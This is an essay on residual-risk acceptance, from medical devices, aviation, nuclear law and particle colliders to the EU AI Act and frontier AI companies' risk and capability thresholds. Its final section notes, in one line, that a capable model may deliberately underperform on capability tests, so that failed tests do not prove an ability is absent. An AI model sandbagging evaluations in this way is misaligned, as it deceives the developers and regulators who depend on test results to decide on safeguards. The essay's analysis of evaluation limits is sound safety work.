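# The limits of residual risk as a guide to catastrophic and deeply uncertain AI risks

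## What residual risk is and what accepting it assumes

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a product's maker has applied safety measures. A driver can still die in a car with airbags, and a sterile implant can still cause an infection. Regulators in many industries therefore ask whether the remaining risk is small enough, rather than demanding that it be zero. When someone with the authority to decide concludes that it is small enough, the product goes into use. Safety engineers call that decision risk acceptance.

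Structured methods for deciding whether to accept residual risk are fairly recent. Van Vroonhoven writes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that engineers brought them into product development after the Second World War, largely because of the growth of aviation and worries about nuclear power. Medical device makers adopted them later, and the European Union has now written them into its AI law. The methods give a sound answer only if people can list the hazards, estimate their probabilities, set an upper limit on the harm and weigh the benefits against it.

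### The vocabulary and the cycle

Most safety standards share a vocabulary, which ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) sets out for the committees that draft them. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some fields use "risk" more loosely. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Residual risk uses the narrower sense, the probability and severity of harm.

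ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. They treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. A safe product therefore still carries risk. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm.

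The manufacturer first describes who will use the product and how, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, and lists the hazards. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm from each hazard and compares the result with a criterion. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it, preferably by changing the design to remove the hazard. Guards and alarms are the second choice because they can fail or users can defeat them, and warnings are the last because users may not read them. The manufacturer then estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the criterion again, repeating the process until the risk meets the criterion or the manufacturer gives up on the product.

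Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer writes its criteria for accepting risk into a plan at the start. Van Vroonhoven explains that this helps keep the later evaluation objective. A team that has spent three years on a device will be tempted to accept whatever risk remains. The manufacturer must also check that a safeguard has not created a new risk or worsened another, and must consider all the remaining risks together, since many small ones can add up to a large one.

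### An infusion pump, with invented numbers

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose its manufacturer lists two hazards. If a nurse removes the tube without closing it, the whole bag can run into the patient at once, and the overdose may be fatal. If the battery runs out unnoticed, the drug stops, and the patient may suffer a serious but reversible injury. The manufacturer decides in advance to accept at most 1 death and 100 such injuries per million infusions.

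It follows the common practice of splitting each probability into two parts, how often the dangerous situation arises and how often that situation leads to harm. The open tube occurs 100 times per million infusions and kills the patient in 1 case out of 20, so it causes 5 deaths per million, which is over the limit. The flat battery occurs 500 times per million and injures the patient in 1 case out of 10, so it causes 50 injuries per million, which is within the limit.

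The manufacturer adds a clamp that closes automatically when the tube comes out and works 99 times in 100. The clamp also draws power, so flat batteries become more common. All figures below are invented and, except for the shares, are per million infusions.

| | Open tube (death) | Flat battery (reversible injury) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed beforehand | 1 | 100 |
| Dangerous situations without the clamp | 100 | 500 |
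| Share that lead to harm | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Harm without the clamp | 5 | 50 |
| Dangerous situations with the clamp | 1 | 800 |
| Residual harm with the clamp | 0.05 | 80 |

Both remaining risks now meet their limits, even though the safeguard raised one of them. The pump's residual risk is 0.05 deaths and 80 injuries per million infusions, which a manager can formally accept.

### How small is small enough

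The pump's limits were arbitrary. Industries set theirs in different ways, and the simplest is for a regulator to publish a number. AI companies and researchers have borrowed this idea and call the limits risk thresholds. For large aircraft in the United States, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) ties the allowed probability of a failure to its severity. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is a hundred times higher for failures that might kill a few people.

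The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the arithmetic behind the billion. The aim is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use up a hundredth of that allowance:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would accumulate 60 million hours. If each type of catastrophic failure occurred at its maximum allowed rate, the expected number of failures of any one type over the life of the fleet would be 0.06, so nobody would expect to see one. Across all 100 types, the expected number would be 6. This total depends on the assumption that there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft.

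The FAA treats meeting the numerical target as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough, because the analysis is itself uncertain. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be, so the designer has to assume that a part will break. There are narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or need extremely rare conditions.

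British nuclear regulation limits the risk to an individual. The Health and Safety Executive's 1992 guidance on nuclear power stations set the maximum tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public. It treated a risk of about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

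ALARP comes from British workplace law. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) the court held that an employer must avert a risk unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The duty is therefore weighted towards safety, and it does not end when a product passes a numerical limit. In the pump example, a second, independent clamp would cut deaths from 0.05 to 0.0005 per million infusions. If the clamp costs £2,000 per pump and a pump performs 5,000 infusions in its life, the manufacturer would spend about £8 million for each death averted. If preventing a death is valued at a notional £2 million, the cost is about four times the benefit. British regulators have never fixed a factor for gross disproportion, so whether four times is enough is open to argument.

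ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the current edition of ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. If a risk still fails the criterion and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may use benefit-risk balancing, which considers whether the benefits of the device outweigh the risk. Suppose the pump's clamp worked only 70 times in 100. The open tube would then cause 1.5 deaths per million infusions, over the limit of 1. But if the alternative is a hand-adjusted drip, and dosing errors with drips kill 20 patients per million, the pump is the better choice. Without such an advantage, the manufacturer would have to modify the pump or restrict its use, and if that failed, as van Vroonhoven puts it, "development must be abandoned".

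This is defensible because the patient on the pump, who bears most of the risk, also gets the treatment. A second judgement, made closer to the person at risk, also follows the manufacturer's. The manufacturer must disclose significant residual risks so that users can choose another device, and ISO leaves the decision to use the device in a particular procedure outside the standard. ISO notes that some of these decisions belong to a doctor who knows the patient's state of health, or depend on the patient's own opinion.

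### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies this scheme to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes AI used for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. (A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models.) The current Article 9(5) (consolidated version of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page) requires measures that reduce both the "relevant residual risk" from each hazard and the system's total residual risk to a level judged acceptable. The rest of the article follows the familiar cycle of identifying risks, estimating them, reducing them by design where technically feasible, controlling what remains and informing users. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance.

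The duty has two limits. The identification step covers the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", with data gathered after release as a way to find others. Article 9(3) also restricts the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or technical information.

Article 9(5) specifies neither a level of acceptable risk nor who judges it, though in practice the provider has to decide first because it runs the risk management system. The Commission's draft required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the institutions were still negotiating, called that draft unworkable and favoured amendments that would have introduced reasonableness and a comparison of costs with benefits. The final text replaces "any" with "relevant", but the phrase has no settled meaning yet.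 *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to read it in the light of ALARP and the legal principles of precaution and proportionality.

They also do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Legislators postponed the requirements partly because the technical standards and the national bodies that will assess compliance were delayed.

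### The four conditions

Each step of the cycle can produce an answer only if a certain condition holds. All four conditions roughly hold for the pump, and removing them one at a time shows what each contributes.

*The hazards can be listed.* If radio signals from a nearby device can change the pump's dose setting and nobody has thought of this, the table omits the hazard. The calculated residual risk is still 0.05 deaths per million, and the arithmetic is correct, but patients die at a higher rate. Hazards missing from an assessment because nobody has thought of them are called unknown unknowns. Standards allow for them. Aircraft designers add margins for unforeseeable conditions, and a device manufacturer must look for previously unidentified hazards after release and reopen its assessment when it finds one. This is reasonable for a pump because the harm occurs one patient at a time and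 the manufacturer can recall the product after the first reports.

*The probabilities can be estimated.* Suppose the clamp is a new design with no service record, and engineers' estimates of how often it will fail run from 1 time in 100 to 1 time in 2. The death rate could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 2.5 per million. The limit falls within that range, so the comparison can't show whether the risk is acceptable. Regulators sometimes acknowledge that a probability can't be estimated. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to determine its probability, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers it infeasible at present to quantify errors by crews and maintenance staff.

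*The harm is bounded.* At worst, one pump can kill its patient. Suppose instead that many hospitals' pumps, which together perform 10 million infusions a year, are connected to a single server, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty update kills 5,000 patients in one night. The expected toll is 5 deaths a year, or 0.5 per million infusions. Added to the existing 0.05, this still meets the limit of 1. The possible disaster is therefore acceptable under a criterion written for separate accidents, even though a recall after the first reports would come too late. Under this criterion, every tenfold increase in the possible toll requires a tenfold lower probability, so if nobody can put a ceiling on the toll, there is no probability at which the manufacturer can stop reducing the risk.

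*The benefits can be weighed against the harm.* The case for accepting the pump with the weaker clamp, at 1.5 deaths per million, rested entirely on the 20 deaths from hand-adjusted drips. If nobody has measured the deaths from drips, the manufacturer has a risk above its limit and nothing to set against it. Another possibility is that patients do no better on the pump than on the drip, and the gain is that the hospital saves money. ISO counts as benefits only effects on a person's health, on the management of patients or on public health. Savings are none of these, and the patients who bear the risk have not agreed to bear it to save the hospital money.

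Specialists call uncertainty deep when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. This goes beyond ordinary gaps in the data. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, lists missing data, measurement error and unreliable sources as everyday causes of uncertainty, and adds that some uncertainties about a given prediction may be impossible to resolve, an idea he traces to Keynes in 1921. The engineers who disagree about the clamp do not yet face deep uncertainty, because a few thousand trials on a test bench would settle their dispute. They would face it if no test could reproduce the conditions of use, or if they disagreed about what a failure would lead to. Even then they would know that they disagreed and could decline to sign, but they would have no such warning of an unknown unknown like the radio signal.

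## Doubts raised by nuclear power, software and physics experiments

### Kalkar and Fukushima

The leading case on residual risk (*Restrisiko*) in German nuclear law concerned a fast breeder, a type of reactor that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in western Germany. Officials granted the first construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site went to court to stop the project. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology.

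In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that the Act permitted no residual damage but let officials license a plant even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it had to be. The court said that uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical reason come from the limits of human knowledge, that nobody can escape them, and that all citizens must bear them as a burden of living in society.

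Unlike the patient on the infusion pump, the farmer got no treatment in return for the risk and could not choose another device. The court answered that parliament had decided to promote nuclear energy and was politically responsible for the consequences. It added that parliament might have to reconsider if new developments cast doubt on that decision.

In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, argued for extending the lives of Germany's reactors. She reconsidered after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, cooling failed at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactor cores melted. In *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* (2011), her statement to parliament that June, she said that people could accept the residual risk of nuclear energy only if they were convinced that, as far as anyone could judge, it would never materialise. She said she had been convinced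 of this for a high-technology country with high safety standards, but "now it has occurred."

Merkel's concern was the reliability of the risk assumptions and probability analyses on which politicians had to base their decisions. She did not claim that German reactors had become more dangerous, and said everyone knew that Germany would not suffer the same earthquake and tsunami. One accident in Japan is weak evidence about the failure rate of a reactor in Bavaria, but better evidence about how far to trust an expert who calls a meltdown practically impossible. Merkel was therefore challenging the second of the four conditions, that the probabilities can be estimated. The error mattered so much to her because of the third condition, that harm is bounded. She thought the consequences of a nuclear accident, in area and duration, far exceeded the risks of every other energy source.

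Eight German reactors stayed shut and the other nine were to close by the end of 2022. The Constitutional Court found most of this accelerated phase-out lawful in *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016). Parliament's earlier decision to accept the residual risk had been lawful, but German law allowed it to reverse that decision.

### How much a test can show

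Merkel complained that an estimate had turned out to be unreliable. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that for complex software, engineers may have no way to obtain a sufficiently low estimate in the first place. Software fails because particular combinations of inputs trigger design faults, not because it wears out, so an engineer cannot overload it on a test bench and infer that it will survive gentler use.

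The obvious alternative is to run the program and count failures. Suppose it has run for t₀ hours without one. Assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the tester starts with no opinion about that rate. The probability that the program will run for a further t hours without failing is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours calls for roughly even odds of a billion more failure-free hours. Reaching those odds takes a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years. The fleet in the earlier aviation example flies 60 million hours in its whole life, which is 6% of the hours needed.

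A tester who already has good reason to trust the program needs less. But Littlewood and Strigini found that the other sources of trust do not close a gap of several orders of magnitude:

- *A good track record.* If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short.
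- *Redundancy.* Several teams can write the same program independently, so that one version catches another's mistakes. In experiments this helped much less than independent failures would imply, partly because different teams stumble over the same difficult inputs.
- *Mathematical proof.* A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

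Regulators had noticed the problem. The aviation industry's software guidelines set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could support one, and prescribed good practice instead. British nuclear guidance told assessors never to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. The British rule makes the uncertainty more explicit, since it obliges the designer to add a separate safeguard.

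Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought the basic message still held. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more hours of operation, but the main doubt then became whether the simulator and the check that decides if an output is correct could be trusted. Requirements had meanwhile grown stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B twenty years before. They also denied having set a universal limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because a protection system of a few lines of code is much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

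The software may still be safe. Some complex systems have proved extremely reliable. Bell telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But engineers learned this by operating very many switches, and telephone companies could tolerate some failures. The objection is again to the second condition, and it is strongest where the first failure would be intolerable.

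### The colliders

Physicists faced such a case in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter". If strange matter is stable, a negatively charged strangelet that lived long enough might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this could not happen.

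They also had an empirical argument. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. Two groups, led by Busza and by Dar, used this to calculate upper bounds on the risk. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then 6 billion.

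| Bound on the risk over ten years of operation | Probability of destroying the Earth | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main bound | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Busza's group, intermediate assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Dar's group had called its bound "safe and stringent" and said that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, it would add up to about 1 over that time. Busza's group had first published bounds ten times weaker than those in the table and described even 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group withdrew the remark, declined to say what risk was acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments.

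Kent stressed that a bound on the risk is not an estimate of it. The true risk may well be zero, and is exactly zero if current theory is right. But officials who rely on the bound alone should ask whether they would proceed if the risk were as high as the bound allows. Nobody would authorise a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, and on ordinary assumptions about risk aversion, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. The leader of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of people who would die. Yet safety engineers do the same calculation for an infusion pump, and anyone who rejects it for the largest possible accident should explain what should replace it.

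Kent then worked out what limit would be consistent with British radiation rules for nuclear waste, which did not tolerate a risk above about one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than a handful, so the equivalent limit for killing everyone is 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the people who would otherwise live over the next billion years lowers it to 10⁻²².

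One objection to Kent's limits is that they ignore the benefits of the research. Kent partly agreed, since physics might one day save many lives, but said the laboratory had called the risk negligible and had never argued that the benefits justified it. A second objection is that a large asteroid may already pose an extinction risk of around 10⁻⁹ per year, so a smaller artificial risk hardly matters. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 unconsenting people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. A third is that such strict limits would stop all progress. Kent thought this conclusion premature because nobody had seriously tried to meet the limits, and suggested that more theoretical work and preliminary experiments could have considerably tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk.

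Kent's critique concerns the third and fourth conditions. The laboratory treated a probability that is small for a harm to one person as small enough for a possible harm to everyone, and never weighed that risk against a benefit. It also lacked a limit fixed in advance, which ISO 14971 requires a pump maker to have. The only precedent Kent found was a remark attributed to Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the underlying theory, suggested that Compton had made the number up.

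### When the safety argument may be wrong

With the bounds set aside, the case for RHIC rested on theory, and the question became how far to trust a theoretical argument that says a disaster is nearly impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a general answer. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe *if* its own argument is sound. The public wants to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so

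P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The result is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had given 10⁻²⁰ instead, the result would barely change. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), but one mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A number that small is almost uninformative, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much greater.

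A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. American weapons designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

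The RHIC case also had a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and bounded the risk at less than 10⁻¹² per year, which was lower than the earlier bound. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts easily miss flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

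The formula is difficult to apply because nobody has data on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a billion rather than one in a thousand, the original report was right. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, and use the formula to show what a defender of the LHC would have to believe. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence without a further argument.

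They also considered the objection that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower. This is correct for a middling probability, but if the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion and could be far higher. Doubting the formula makes little difference. Someone who thinks it has a 90% chance of being wrong should still arrive at about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

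The argument undermines the second condition, and to some extent the first, because an unnoticed flaw may hide a hazard that nobody listed. It also suggests using several independent arguments, so that the public is exposed only if all of them fail. The LHC's safety analysis did this. It argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate; that one that did not would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger; and that even a stable, neutral one would either grow too slowly to matter, or others like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

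### Ruin

Even a very small probability, correctly estimated, may be too high if people keep taking the risk. If an activity has a 1% chance of destroying everything each time, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving it 100 times is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance of destruction is one in 10,000, the chance of survival falls to about 37% after 10,000 repetitions. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, and whoever makes the next one can use the same reasoning.

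Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) built a theory of precaution on this in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They distinguish harm from which a system can recover from ruin, which is permanent. A gambler who loses everything, for example, has nothing left to bet and cannot win it back. They measure harm by the destruction integrated over the time it lasts. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. This is incompatible with the third condition and makes the fourth impossible to satisfy.

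The repetition argument is sound, but it depends on the risk staying the same. If each new risk is half the last, starting from 1%, the chance of surviving all of them is about 98%, however long the series. A society that learns quickly enough can therefore keep taking risks. The step to infinite harm is weaker. If any non-zero probability of ruin counts as infinitely bad, a 1 in 10 chance is no worse than 1 in 10⁴⁰, and there is no basis for choosing between two options that both carry some chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues respond that some risks are practically zero, such as the risk from natural variation, which has not ended life in over 3 billion years.

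They also confine the rule to harm that can spread through a whole system, so its application depends almost entirely on deciding which harms can. They put genetically modified crops in this class because the plants can spread and interbreed across the globe. They exclude nuclear power in small quantities because specialists have studied its dangers extensively and an accident stays local. For that, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Merkel had reached the opposite conclusion about nuclear power three years earlier.

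### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved that a serious harm is likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease and often acted too late to prevent severe damage. A weak version, which few people object to, appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require action, or put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

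In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended the maximin rule for a narrow set of cases. The rule is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it everywhere would be absurd, since nobody would drive to work if they judged driving only by its worst outcome, death. Gardiner took from John Rawls three conditions under which the rule is reasonable: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept. Driving doesn't meet the first condition because crash rates are well known. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, to exclude invented disasters.

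This is precaution in its strongest form because it leaves residual risk in place where residual risk works. It applies only when the second condition fails, the harm is intolerable, and being careful loses little. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) disputes the emphasis on missing probabilities and argues that aversion to risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown odds. On that view, someone who knew that the chance of disaster was exactly 1% could still have good reason to give the worst case extra weight.

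The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argues that there are risks on every side, so a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Germany's phase-out illustrates the point. In the same speech, Merkel told parliament that the country would need at least 10 and more likely 20 gigawatts of additional fossil-fuel capacity within ten years, and burning coal and gas has dangers of its own. She also refused to accept the residual risk of a blackout, however improbable. Her government therefore let the grid regulator keep one of the closed reactors in reserve for two winters, even though closing it had been a precaution against a meltdown.

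Sunstein's objection succeeds against a rule that covers every serious harm. Narrower rules can avoid it, and Sunstein accepts a limited principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Gardiner's conditions give an answer when only one option has an intolerable worst case. For RHIC, not running the collider would have meant losing or delaying some physics, while the feared result of running it was the destruction of the Earth. The conditions are much less helpful for German electricity, because people on both sides could point to an outcome that they would hardly accept.

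A related worry is that anyone could block any activity by describing a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove to be harmless. They reply that there is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection fails when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, and treats AI as such a case.

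*There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticizes Gardiner's rule more directly, denying that it matches people's intuitions even in the standard environmental cases. The paper recommends a collection of practices that cannot be ranked from weak to strong. They are drawn from navigation, where navigators have no single rule for caution near a badly charted coast.

Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic is the hardest of his conditions to apply. A physicist who trusted the theoretical arguments about RHIC would say that a strangelet destroying the planet was not a realistic outcome, so the rule did not forbid anything, while someone who doubted those arguments would say that it was realistic. They would still disagree about whether the safety argument was sound, although they would only have to judge whether the outcome was plausible, without needing a figure such as 2 × 10⁻⁸.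 If they could not settle that, the result would depend on who had the burden of proof, which Taleb and colleagues place on those who want to go ahead.

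## Carrying the method over to frontier AI, and the case for proving safety first

### Risk thresholds and the substitute for them

In 2024 the companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, had no clear limit on the risk to the public they would accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examined whether these companies should adopt risk thresholds like those for aircraft and reactors. Such a threshold might bar a company from releasing a model that would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

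They thought this was in principle the best kind of limit, because it concerns the harm itself. A company could measure the risks from cyberattacks and engineered viruses in the same unit, expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it would do the most good. Setting the limit in advance would also help keep the company's later judgement objective, as with medical devices.

But Koessler and colleagues advised companies to let risk thresholds inform their decisions, not determine them. Risk was hard to estimate because companies had few past incidents to learn from and nobody understood well why AI systems fail. Companies also knew what their models could do, but governments knew more about who might want to misuse them. A strict threshold would reward companies for producing low estimates, which would be easy to do when the estimates left so much room for judgement. A company whose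 estimate exceeded the threshold might therefore have to notify its board or run more tests, rather than stop automatically.

Companies could not simply borrow a limit from another industry either. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability in other industries ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Companies would also have to decide which risks to count. If each counts only the risk it adds to that already posed by its competitors' models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

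Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had settled on capability thresholds. Each published a policy that listed dangerous abilities, such as helping people with basic training to make biological weapons, and tied stronger safeguards to them. In the pump example, this would mean limiting the pump's maximum flow rate instead of the number of deaths. An engineer can measure flow rate on a bench, whereas deaths also depend on nurses and clamps. Likewise, a developer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but the risk also depends on how many people want one and how well society can defend itself.

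Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk was acceptable, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and work out how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded the limit. In practice, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Koessler and colleagues worried that this would make the thresholds too strict, while other critics worried that they would be too lenient.

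### What the company frameworks left out

In April 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review of five companies' frameworks by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. The review compares AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible walker avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting mines, and has some way of avoiding the mines they still can't detect. Most of the companies attempted the first and some attempted the second, but the third was largely missing. No framework gave a figure for the residual risk the company would accept, or a process for estimating that risk.

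Their main technical objection concerns tests. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt does not show that the model lacks it. Users may later find better prompts, and a capable model may deliberately underperform. The frameworks nevertheless treated a model that scored below a threshold as if it *were* below it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Its tests reveal the ability 9 times in 10 when it is there, and never raise a false alarm. These numbers are invented. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is still

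(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

Whether 2.4% is acceptable depends on what the ability could do. A developer that has never estimated how often its tests miss something can't make that judgment. OpenAI's framework, for example, promised new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. This assumes that no dangerous ability will appear after a smaller increase.

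The frameworks also relied on lists. Google DeepMind derived its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat, yet left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues answered that only evidence that the risk was small could justify leaving it out. They wanted companies to publish an estimate of total risk, including risk from unknown unknowns, and the reliability of their safeguards.

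The objection about tests is sound, and it doesn't depend on the critics' view that superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster. Their demand for numbers is more open to question. They accept that the first numbers would be guesses, but say that publishing them would let outsiders dispute them. Companies would still have an incentive to produce low estimates, which is why the critics also want auditors and regulators with the power to stop dangerous research. They suspect that companies avoid publishing totals because honest ones would make them look reckless, though they concede they can only guess at the mixture of motives and mistakes. The frameworks they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and companies have since revised them.

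### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

A company would struggle to put a number on hazards that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the central problem in analysing AI risk. An analyst needs a set of possible outcomes before assigning probabilities to them. With a new drug, that set is largely known. The drug may damage the liver, for example, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so the main question is how often it will happen. With frontier AI, the set is incomplete because nobody has thought of some of the outcomes.

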